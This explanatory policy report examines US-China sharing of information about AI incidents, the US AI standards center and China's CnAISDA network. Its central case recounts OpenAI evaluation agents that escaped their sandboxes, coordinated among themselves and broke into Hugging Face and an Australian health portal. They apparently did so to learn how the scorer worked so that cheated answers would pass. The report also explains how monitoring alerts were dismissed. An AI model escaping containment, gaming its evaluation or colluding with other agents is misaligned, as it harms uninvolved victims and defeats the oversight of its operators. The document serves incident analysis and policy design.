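# The US and Chinese AI safety institutes and the sharing of AI incident information

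## What an AI incident is and what two governments could tell each other about it

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system does actual harm. Each side will need people who can understand what went wrong inside a model, and two existing bodies look like candidates for that work. One is a center in the US Commerce Department, founded as the US AI Safety Institute. The other is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions launched in February 2025. Neither government has publicly given either body a place in the channel. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Stephen Wu, founder of the investment fund Carthage Capital, raised two open questions about the agreement, whether the text defines an "incident" and who sits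 at each end of the channel.

### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Analysts of the channel keep returning to a case that began as a test. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The company ran its models as agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer without step-by-step direction, and switched off some of the usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed-off virtual computer.

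Some of the tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by an OpenAI model before July, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another. On July 8, agents that were stuck began leaving messages on an internal server that OpenAI kept for distributing software packages. They reached the internet through flaws in the same server. The agents considered Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models and datasets, a likely place to find material about the test, and on July 10 one agent found 14 exposed user credentials for the platform. OpenAI later reported that, between July 11 and July 13, agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, collected production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

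The count of agents comes from outside OpenAI. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, sent three people to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 that joined the attack. The agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. An internal research model accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, accounted for perhaps 5%. These are the best independent figures available, but OpenAI decided which dates and questions were in scope and could redact non-public information. The investigators also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they call often unreliable.

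Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. According to Dubach's summary of the company's timeline, its monitoring flagged the intrusion and it cut off access on July 13. Three days later, the company published *Security incident disclosure* (2026), in which it referred to an "attacker" and said an autonomous agent system had driven the intrusion from end to end. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know which model was behind the agents. It could have been a commercial model whose restrictions someone had bypassed or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

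On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's own alarm went off on July 19. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind and contacted the company again. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials. On July 21 OpenAI publicly disclosed that the two companies were investigating the same event. The source of the intrusion had stayed unknown for a week after Hugging Face shut the agents out, and for nine days after they first got into its production systems.

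OpenAI now concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. In late May, a team inside the company had seen agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents' activity, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

Accounts of the motive differ. Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions, according to the company's timeline, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers. They mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, in case it rejected answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer did not check for this, so they gained nothing. For a foreign government, the disagreement matters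 less than all three organisations' agreement that no human ordered the attack. But the investigators reached their finding using some 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning, which a victim does not have.

### Why a victim abroad could take it for an attack

Hugging Face had evidence that a capable intruder had planted a malicious dataset, stolen credentials, spread through several internal clusters over a weekend and encrypted the payloads. The intruder worked from a hijacked sandbox that belonged to another company's customer, so the trail led first to an uninvolved party. A good state hacking unit would leave much the same traces. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 separate actions but still could not identify the source. On the day OpenAI came forward, Thailand's computer emergency response team, ThaiCERT, issued *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI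 Agent* (2026), a notice that described the event as a cyberattack by "attackers".

Both companies were American, and Hugging Face's chief executive quickly said that he saw no malicious intent. Schneier, a security technologist, asked his readers to imagine the same intrusion by a Chinese company's model: "This would be an international crisis." Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the think tank GovAI, said in Channel 4 News' *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis* that if a US agent hacks a Chinese website, or a Chinese agent hacks an American one, each government needs some way to persuade the other that nobody intended it.

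Part of this hypothetical has already happened. OpenAI agents got into an Australian government health data portal in June 2026. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian government in September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called OpenAI's chief executive to complain, but the dispute went little further, because Australia is a US ally and received the explanation along with the news. If a Chinese ministry had found the same agents in its systems in June, it would have had three months to draw its own conclusions before OpenAI explained what had happened.

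Late discovery also limits what any hotline can do. Until July 20 nobody at OpenAI had connected its agents with Hugging Face, so Washington would have had nothing to announce. The connection emerged when one company asked another about a set of stolen credentials. A channel used only for announcements would have carried nothing in the week when a foreign victim most needed it, but if it also allowed questions such as "is this yours?", one might have prompted somebody at OpenAI to look. Such delays seem to be common. CNA reported in November that OpenAI and other AI firms had disclosed a series of further breakouts, often weeks or months afterwards, and in some cases only because independent researchers had found them.

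### Incident, near miss and vulnerability

Whether an event like this belongs in the channel depends on how the two governments define an incident. The most readily available definition comes from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy market economies that includes the United States but not China. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) built on a survey of more than 30 existing frameworks. The four co-chairs of the expert group behind the work included one official from the White House and one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US center's parent agency.

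Perset and Aranda define an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes actual harm. The harm can be direct or indirect, and it falls into four categories: people's health; the running of critical infrastructure; human rights and other legal protections; and property, communities or the environment. Unauthorized access to someone else's computers is not listed explicitly. It fits most easily under property, which they extend to the finances and reputation of organizations. They also count harm done before a system's release and harm that arises when agents interact. On that reading, the Hugging Face intrusion was an AI incident, even though it began in a laboratory test.

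A near miss is an event that could plausibly have become an incident but caused no harm. Perset and Aranda include near misses in the broader category "AI hazard". In one reported case, an American military analyst used a chatbot to assess a Chinese ship. The chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying nuclear materials, and US aircraft were reportedly in the air to intercept it before anybody caught the mistake. The source, Head Topics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship*, is an aggregator's summary of somebody else's essay, so the details may be unreliable. An incident usually has a victim who can raise the alarm, but the only people who know about a near miss are the ones who made the error, and they have good reason to keep quiet. A rule that requires reporting only after harm occurs would not cover the ship case.

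A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that somebody could exploit, whether or not anybody has. Perset and Aranda do not define vulnerabilities separately, and their "hazard" may be broad enough to include them, but there are practical reasons to distinguish the two. Only the software's maker can repair the flaw, and until the repair is released, anybody else who learns of the flaw, including a rival government, can exploit it. The July case also shows how little a vulnerability report does for a potential victim. On July 6 OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the package-server software, about a flaw that agents had used to gain administrator rights. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7, and within two days agents had found other flaws and were on the internet again. JFrog had learned from the report what to repair, but Hugging Face had learned nothing from it, though it needed to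 know that agents were breaking out of their sandboxes.

The OECD also defines a "serious" incident, which requires a death, serious damage to health, property or rights, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to judge what is serious, so Washington and Beijing could adopt the same text and still disagree about whether the Hugging Face incident was serious. A working channel therefore also needs a severity threshold, an agreed level of harm or danger above which one side must notify the other.

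### Notification, lessons and statistics

"Sharing incident information" covers three activities with little in common.

| | Urgent notification | Lesson sharing | Pooled statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours or days | Weeks or months | Once or twice a year |
| Detail | What happened, whether anybody intended it, whom to call | Causes, failed safeguards, remedies, usually without names | Counts by type and severity |
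| Sensitivity | High: it admits a fault while the damage may still be spreading | Varies: technical detail can help a rival or an attacker | Low |
| In the July case | "These are our company's agents and nobody sent them" | The reports of August 26 | One entry in a table |

An urgent notification can be very short, because the other government needs to know only whose system it is dealing with and how to stop it, not to have the model or its transcripts. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* describes an idea that negotiators discussed before the September summit, under which each side would tell the other when one of its autonomous systems had done something that could be mistaken for an attack. The hard part is deciding which incidents warrant a notification. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that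 a likely trigger would be an agent getting unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An agent's unauthorized access to a foreign equivalent of Hugging Face would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's.

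Lessons cannot be shared that quickly. METR estimates that a full investigation of an agent's misbehaviour could take weeks or months, The Decoder reported, though a narrower first inquiry could establish basic facts sooner. In the July case, 44 days passed between the end of the attack and the published findings. A government could share some of those findings abroad with little risk. For example, it would be useful to any laboratory to know that agents with impossible tasks and no accepted way of giving up will look for a way around the test, and this can be explained without naming a model. Other material is more sensitive. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed the investigators to print only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, even though it had invited them in.

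Pooled statistics are the easiest information to share, but they are also very easy to get wrong because totals kept under different counting rules cannot be added together. The OECD wrote its definitions partly to support a common reporting framework and its public AI Incidents Monitor, but two countries could still count the same events differently. In July 2026, the agents broke into Hugging Face, took over another company's customer application, used a third party's account for storage and then gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own clusters. Depending on its counting rule, a country could record these events as one incident or four.

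### What an AI safety institute is

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models, studies how they fail and develops ways to measure their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in the same week of November 2023, and Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada followed. Most depend on companies to cooperate and cannot compel them to.

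That separates them from a regulator such as the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which can order a company to act and punish it if it refuses. A computer emergency response team takes in reports of attacks on computers, circulates warnings and helps victims fix the vulnerabilities, usually within hours. It can do this without knowing why a model behaved as it did. A foreign ministry speaks for the state, and only someone with that authority can credibly assure another government that no attack was intended. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that an incident touching nuclear command systems should quickly reach the two leaders themselves.

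An institute could check whether the assurance is true. Its staff could read the transcripts, rerun the model under the same conditions and judge whether the behaviour came from training or from a person's instructions. In July two private organisations did part of this at OpenAI's invitation, using roughly $400,000 worth of free access to AI models. Triolo thought a notification system would need dedicated technical staff, who might work through the existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies.

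### A note on names

The US government now writes "super intelligence", or SI, where most others write AI. The White House used the term in its statement on the September summit and said the two leaders had agreed on it, but the Chinese foreign ministry's statement used "AI". VOA, which the US government funds, calls Hugging Face an "SI platform". In the research literature, superintelligence means a system far more capable than any human, so American documents can seem to be about a more distant technology than they are. The US center was founded as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and was called CAISSI by October 2026.

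## The US center and its mandate

The US center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical guidance. Under each of its names, the center has tested models that companies chose to share. It has never had a regulator's power to demand a report or impose a remedy.

### Three names since 2023

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a reference page with a machine-written summary, puts its initial budget at $10 million. The page describes the institute as the government's central hub for evaluating AI safety and setting standards, without direct regulatory authority. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the institute in August 2024. It also tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its British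 counterpart, the two governments' first joint evaluation of a model.

NIST set up a consortium alongside the institute in 2024 so that companies, universities and other organizations could advise on how to measure AI safety. It began with about 200 members and grew to about 280. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, NIST never published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. In May 2026 NIST dropped "Safety" from the consortium's name and divided its work among six task groups.

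In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name. The center would stay within NIST, as NIST (2025) told its staff and advisers. In its announcement, which ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* reproduces in part, the department complained that national security had long served as a cover for censorship and regulation, and added that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." The center would evaluate commercial systems, help improve them and make sure that they met national security standards.

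The current list of tasks is in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's own web page. CAISSI is to:

- develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry write voluntary standards;
- sign voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons;
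- assess the capabilities of US and "adversary" systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition;
- look for security vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors;
- work on evaluations with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies;
- represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and help secure US dominance of international standards.

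The opening of this list is almost identical to the 2025 text that SSTI, an organization that follows US science and technology policy, copied from the Commerce announcement. "SI" has replaced "AI", and the list no longer names NIST's Information Technology Laboratory as a partner in the standards work. The change from CAISI to CAISSI therefore seems to have changed little besides the vocabulary. The new name fits a recent executive order that directs agencies to write "super intelligence" in official communications and non-statutory documents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

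None of the six tasks mentions incidents. NIST calls the center industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government, but that role is for companies that want to arrange testing or joint research. A contact point in the incident channel would have to receive messages from Beijing and reply on behalf of the United States. Only the last task deals directly with foreign governments, and its purpose is to protect American companies from foreign rules.

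The center still works with foreign technical bodies. NIST lists joint work between CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), so that partnership survived the change of name in 2025. An exchange with a Chinese body would be much harder to fit under a mandate that refers to adversaries.

### What the companies have agreed to

In May 2026 the center signed agreements with three more developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* states that the agency had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships, presumably with Anthropic and OpenAI, to reflect Lutnick's directions and the AI Action Plan, the White House's AI policy program of July 2025.

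Under the agreements, the center can test a model before its release, assess it again afterwards and carry out other research with the developer. Companies frequently supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that the center can test what the model could do if somebody got past them. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be able to carry one out. Staff from other agencies may take part, and some testing can take place in classified environments. The company can choose whether to use the findings to improve its product.

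By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that had not yet been released. NIST did not break the figure down by company or result. The total shows that the center has skilled testers and regular access to models. But evaluations may range from a check of a single skill to a full examination, so the total alone is a poor measure of how thoroughly the center knows any particular system.

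The center's link to the rest of the government is the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. The center convenes this group of experts from different agencies, who regularly give feedback on its evaluations. If a model caused an incident, the center would already know specialists elsewhere in government who had studied that model or a closely related one. But NIST describes the taskforce as advising on tests and does not mention any authority to direct a response, though an emergency would probably need one agency in charge.

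All of this depends on the companies' consent, since the agreements are voluntary, as are any product improvements that may follow a test. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an opinion article for Project Syndicate, point out that no federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The center would therefore have no such rule to invoke if a company did not disclose that an AI agent had escaped.

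A June 2026 executive order was intended to give the government more visibility into unreleased models, according to *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. CNA reported in October that the center plays a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment. Lee and Hedlin want the White House to make that framework public and binding, or else to work with Congress on a law. The center may therefore no longer rely only on companies' voluntary cooperation, but it still has no published legal power to compel them to cooperate.

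The testing itself also carries a risk, because the center often works with models whose safeguards are reduced, as OpenAI was doing when its agents escaped in July. If an agent escaped from a federal test and entered a Chinese network, Washington would have to persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered the intrusion. Beijing would have little reason to believe the government that was running the agent, especially if defense or intelligence staff had helped with the test.

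### Whether the center has an incident-handling task

A safety test before release might show the center that a model can escape a sandbox. If the model later did escape, the center would still need someone to report when it happened, whose computers the model had reached and whether it was still running. NIST's announcement of the May agreements mentions "information-sharing" in connection with product improvements, knowledge of AI capabilities and the state of international competition, but does not mention incidents.

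The July case suggests that an agreement guarantees little. OpenAI had signed one with the center's predecessor almost two years before its agents entered Hugging Face, yet the published outside investigation came from two private organizations, METR and Redwood Research. The center may have received information privately, but the agreement did not lead to a public government account of the incident.

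The AI Action Plan contains a more direct instruction. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop, quotes the passage. It assigns NIST, "including CAISI", to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries so that standards, response frameworks, best practices and technical capabilities for incident response teams take account of AI. The technical capabilities include "fly-away kits", the portable equipment that responders carry to a victim's site. The task is to prepare others to handle incidents, and it does not include receiving reports, investigating or contacting a foreign government.

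In March 2026, NIST reviewed three workshops the center had held on monitoring AI systems after deployment and recorded repeated calls for guidance on methods, including incident monitoring (NIST, 2026). On May 14, NIST held a workshop on incident management that drew more than 400 participants.

At that workshop, Raunak, of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, and Cihon, of CAISI, proposed two categories of AI incident. In an AI cybersecurity incident, somebody attacks the AI system, for instance by stealing the model or poisoning its training data. In an "AI-induced" incident, the system's development, use or malfunction causes harm. This definition is close to the OECD's, though Raunak and Cihon suggested it might cover only harm to national security and public safety. Their examples range from a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions to a state that uses many accounts with an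 AI provider to run cyberattacks.

Five months later, the center helped write narrower definitions. On October 16, NIST published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) jointly with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and protects national security systems. The document contains ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It defines a "control incident" as an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action.

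This definition does not require harm, and it excludes some very harmful events. If an attacker hides commands in a web page and an AI agent follows them, the agencies treat the agent's action as instructed. The table applies the OECD definition and the October definition to four events, two from 2026 and two invented.

| Event | AI incident under the OECD definition? | Control incident under the October definition? |
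|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet without permission in late May, with no known harm | No, a near miss | Probably |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face in July | Yes | Yes |
| A criminal uses hidden commands to turn a company's agent against a hospital | Yes | No, an adversary gave the instructions |
| A state hacking group uses a commercial model to damage a power grid | Yes | No, the hackers gave the instructions |

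The October definition is very useful for messages between governments because it depends on whether anybody told the agent to act, which is also what a foreign victim most wants to know. That distinction is a drawback in the third case, because a Chinese hospital would need a warning about a hijacked American agent as urgently as about one that had gone astray by itself. The meaning of "near-miss" has also changed. The three agencies use it for an event that fell short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An escape that harms nobody can therefore be an "incident" in an American report and a near miss under the OECD's definition.

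Under the ninth practice, "Notify Government", companies should first meet their legal obligations, including any duty to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA and to inform law enforcement. After that, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies ask them to share incidents and near misses voluntarily with CAISSI and with NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. These reports should focus on the agents' unsanctioned actions and the reasons for them, not only on which systems were compromised.

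That would give the center information it is best equipped to use. CISA may learn that an intruder took credentials from a server, while the center would learn that the intruder was an AI agent trying to find out how a test was scored. The center has been studying this sort of behaviour, and its research blog has a post on how agents cheat in evaluations. However, a company reports first to the agencies to which it has legal duties, and no rule requires it to send the center anything.

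Other practices would make the reports easier to check. Companies should keep tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs from which an investigator can reconstruct an agent's actions and reasoning. They should also preserve the model's weights, the numerical values that determine its behaviour, as far as an investigation needs them. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them, because METR and Redwood found their own AI readers often unreliable. The center can benefit from these practices only if the company lets it see the evidence.

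There is also no common scale of severity. The agencies tell each organization to set its own criteria and scores for incidents and near misses, and they list "Incident Severity Scores" as a subject for future work. Two American companies could therefore report the same escape at different levels, even before the US and China have to agree on a severity threshold.

Though voluntary, the practices may still put pressure on companies. The National Law Review article predicts that they will become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, with effects on contracts, insurance and litigation. Frances Green, a lawyer who co-wrote the article, contributes to NIST's consortium, so she knows the work from inside but may also rate its influence highly. A court would apply that pressure long after an incident, so it would do little for a government that needed an answer the same day.

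On November 2, NIST published a report on the May workshop. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the report, lists incident information sharing and clearer responsibilities among the areas for future work. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes plans to revise NIST's main guide to computer security incidents. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. NIST also plans a "community of interest" whose members would exchange lessons and might rehearse incidents in tabletop exercises.

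NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), another set of slides, from the May workshop, defines incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body, and information sharing as a continuous exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. The October practices bring the center into information sharing, but they do not require companies to report to it or require it to pass anything on to another country.

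### Testing Chinese models

The center cannot make American companies hand over unreleased models, but anyone can download an open-weight Chinese model. NIST reported an evaluation of several leading models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek while the center was still called CAISI. The center evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and later assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, released on June 16. Both models are open-weight, so the center could in principle test them on its own computers without the developers' agreement or knowledge.

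The US center's mandate includes assessing how capable adversaries' AI systems are, how widely people are adopting foreign ones, and who is ahead in the competition. It also includes checking whether the systems have vulnerabilities or hidden malicious behaviour that could hurt their users. These questions matter to an American agency deciding whether to allow a Chinese model on its network. Investigating an incident is different because it requires explaining why a particular agent, with particular tools and instructions, did what it did.

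Still, the tests build skills that an investigation would need. Suppose China told the United States that an agent running on GLM-5.2 had entered an American network by mistake. The center could obtain the same model, give it a similar task and see whether it behaved the same way. To do this properly, it would also need the agent's instructions and scaffolding, the software that connects a model to its tools. A successful rerun would make the Chinese explanation more plausible, but it would not rule out that a person had given the order, because a model that escapes by itself in a test could still have been told to do so in the real incident.

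Unreleased models are a bigger obstacle because outsiders cannot download them, as was the case with the internal research model behind most of the July attack. If a Chinese laboratory had a similar accident, the center's experience with published Chinese models would be of limited use until the laboratory or the Chinese government supplied logs, access to the model, or both.

The tests also affect how Beijing is likely to see the center. American staff who verify a Chinese incident report may work for the same body that searches Chinese models for backdoors and measures how far behind China is. The two jobs are compatible in principle, and the center may be the best-qualified civilian body for both. But a Chinese laboratory would have good reason to ask whether the center would use the details of an accident it reported in the next assessment of its products.

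### Budget and the planned move to the White House

The center's budget is usually reported as $15 million a year. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, gives this as the current operating budget. Lee and Hedlin use the same figure and put the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute at nearly $90 million, about six times as much. Neither source is an official budget document, and the center's own page doesn't list its budget or staff numbers. The two governments also may not count the same things, such as computing power or help from other agencies, but the gap is large enough that it would probably remain after some correction.

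Citing Stanford University's AI Index, Lee and Hedlin add that American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one. These counts do not measure the two institutes' workloads exactly, because the British institute also tests American models. But they do show how many domestic models there are for the American center to examine before it turns to Chinese systems or incidents.

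IFP estimates that the center would need at least $84 million a year to carry out all the Action Plan's tasks on AI readiness. It wants Congress to raise the center's appropriation for fiscal year 2027 and create a foundation to help NIST find talent. IFP is arguing for more money, but even if the center needed only half that amount, its present budget would cover only about a third of the need. Staff who spent several weeks investigating an incident would have to leave other work undone, and the center's other work has grown. For example, it has agreed to support evaluations when federal agencies buy AI.

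The center may also soon lose some of its leaders. On October 12, CNA carried a Reuters summary of a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials, whom the report did not name, to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center about six months earlier. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes its AI decisions. Neither the White House nor the department could be reached for immediate comment.

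It is unclear whether the three officials have moved. One of their intended supervisors, Cairncross, has since left, and the administration announced his departure in November. He had at times clashed with colleagues and technology executives over how to increase oversight of the leading models without burdensome rules, Hindustan Times reported. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, has been chosen to succeed him but cannot act in the post while she awaits Senate confirmation. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is therefore to serve as acting cyber director, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*.

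Clayton also chairs the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force working on how companies report AI incidents. If the October plan goes ahead unchanged, the three officials will answer partly to him. That could speed up a warning, because the people who understand the models would be close to someone with the authority to act on it. It would also put them partly under the head of US intelligence while companies are still deciding how much to tell the center voluntarily.

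## CnAISDA and its place in China's system

CnAISDA is much more loosely organized than the US center. It links eight existing institutions, and its listed address and telephone number belong to Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Chinese government supports it, but the terms of that support and CnAISDA's legal standing are unclear. Since February 2025 it has represented China in talks with foreign AI safety institutes. Its usefulness after an AI incident would depend almost entirely on its members and the ministries that oversee them.

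### From rival bids to a network

The push for a Chinese institute came largely from scientists and policy experts who had joined foreign debates about extreme AI risks. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) trace its history in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace that draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and party documents. China attended the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, where Britain and the United States announced their institutes. In June 2024, several Chinese panelists at a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) spoke in favor of a Chinese institute. In July, the Communist Party's leaders adopted the goal of an "AI safety supervision and regulation system", without saying which risks it should cover.

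Several groups then seem to have competed for the role. New institutes opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese AI safety institute. In September 2024 Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, showed a slide in a United Nations speech that presented a national research network as China's rough equivalent. Two months later the international network of AI safety institutes held its first meeting. It had ten members, and China was not among them. Some Chinese experts joined parts of the meeting but had no formal seat, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025), an analysis from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy.

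With a network, the government did not have to choose a single institution. Canada, France and India had also divided the job among existing institutions. The first member list still left out some contenders, including the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which Zeng directs, and a similarly named group in Shanghai.

CnAISDA debuted on February 11, 2025, at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing led China's official delegation, which kept a low profile, according to an attendee's account in Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*. Academics did most of the talking about the new body. Xue Lan, who chaired the event, introduced it as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute and said it would represent the Chinese side in dialogue with the other institutes, according to *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully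 Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), published by his own institute at Tsinghua, the Institute for AI International Governance.

In Chinese, CnAISDA is called a "network" for AI "development and safety". Its English name uses "association" instead and puts safety first. Singer and colleagues think the different wording may be a way of appealing to foreign audiences while keeping development first at home.

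### The eight members

The members range from universities to research units of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT):

- Tsinghua University hosts the network and employs most of its best-known experts.
- Peking University is a founding member, but its part is hard to see. None of the speakers named in the institute's accounts of the Paris launch and of a 2026 event in Shanghai came from there.
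- BAAI, a government-backed research center, tests models and brings together much of Beijing's AI research community.
- The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which is also state-backed, tests models for dangerous capabilities and has published a framework for managing the risks.
- The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute helped organize the Paris launch.
- The Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences contributes Zeng, who works on AI ethics and safety and has briefed the UN Security Council.
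- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under MIIT, tests models and has close ties to industry. In December 2024 an alliance within CAICT released safety commitments signed by 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent.
- The China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), also under MIIT, does research for the government and coordinates more than twenty organizations, among them the China Semiconductor Industry Association.

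Singer and colleagues call CCID the most surprising member of CnAISDA, because it had little connection to AI in particular. They suggest that it may provide administrative support or advocate for industrial development among members more concerned with safety.

Three of the eight, CAICT, BAAI and the Shanghai laboratory, have done substantial testing. Some of their tests look for content that the government considers harmful to China's image, while others check whether a model could help somebody make a dangerous chemical. The quality of the tests is sometimes unclear. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a later AI Frontiers article by the three Carnegie authors, says the Shanghai laboratory has used Inspect, the evaluation software of Britain's AI Security Institute. The laboratory's work is therefore probably the easiest for a foreign institute to check. The article also judges China's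 AI safety work far less mature than America's.

### Fu Ying, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan

Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, has been CnAISDA's main public spokesperson. She announced it in Paris and in an article for the South China Morning Post, although Carnegie researchers found no mention of her on its website. She heads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which has held a dialogue on AI with the Brookings Institution since October 2019. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* counts twelve rounds of the dialogue, funded by private foundations. The two sides also wrote a glossary that lists American and Chinese definitions of AI terms in national security side by side, and updated it in January 2026. That experience could help officials agree on what counts as an "incident."

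Andrew Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, and has received a public letter of praise from President Xi Jinping. He runs Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and its AI college. He is also a main convener of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists have issued joint warnings. At a Shanghai conference in 2024, he compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than humans and said that if people did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated."

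Xue Lan leads the Institute for AI International Governance and advises the State Council, China's cabinet. He also chaired an advisory body of the Ministry of Science and Technology that published ethical norms for AI in 2021. The norms include a call to keep AI under human control at all times.

These people can probably get a message to senior officials quickly. But none of them appears to hold an office with the authority to order a company to hand over its logs or to assure Washington, on China's behalf, that nobody intended an attack. An American official who called Tsinghua during an incident might therefore get a well-informed answer that did not commit the Chinese government to anything.

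### Its functions and its record

In June 2025, Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA mainly represented China in international discussions of AI, including those with other safety institutes, and also advised the government. They saw few signs that it would take on domestic work such as testing frontier models independently, and it had no evident power to supervise companies. It did not appear to have its own staff, research teams or budget, whereas Britain's institute started with more than 100 staff.

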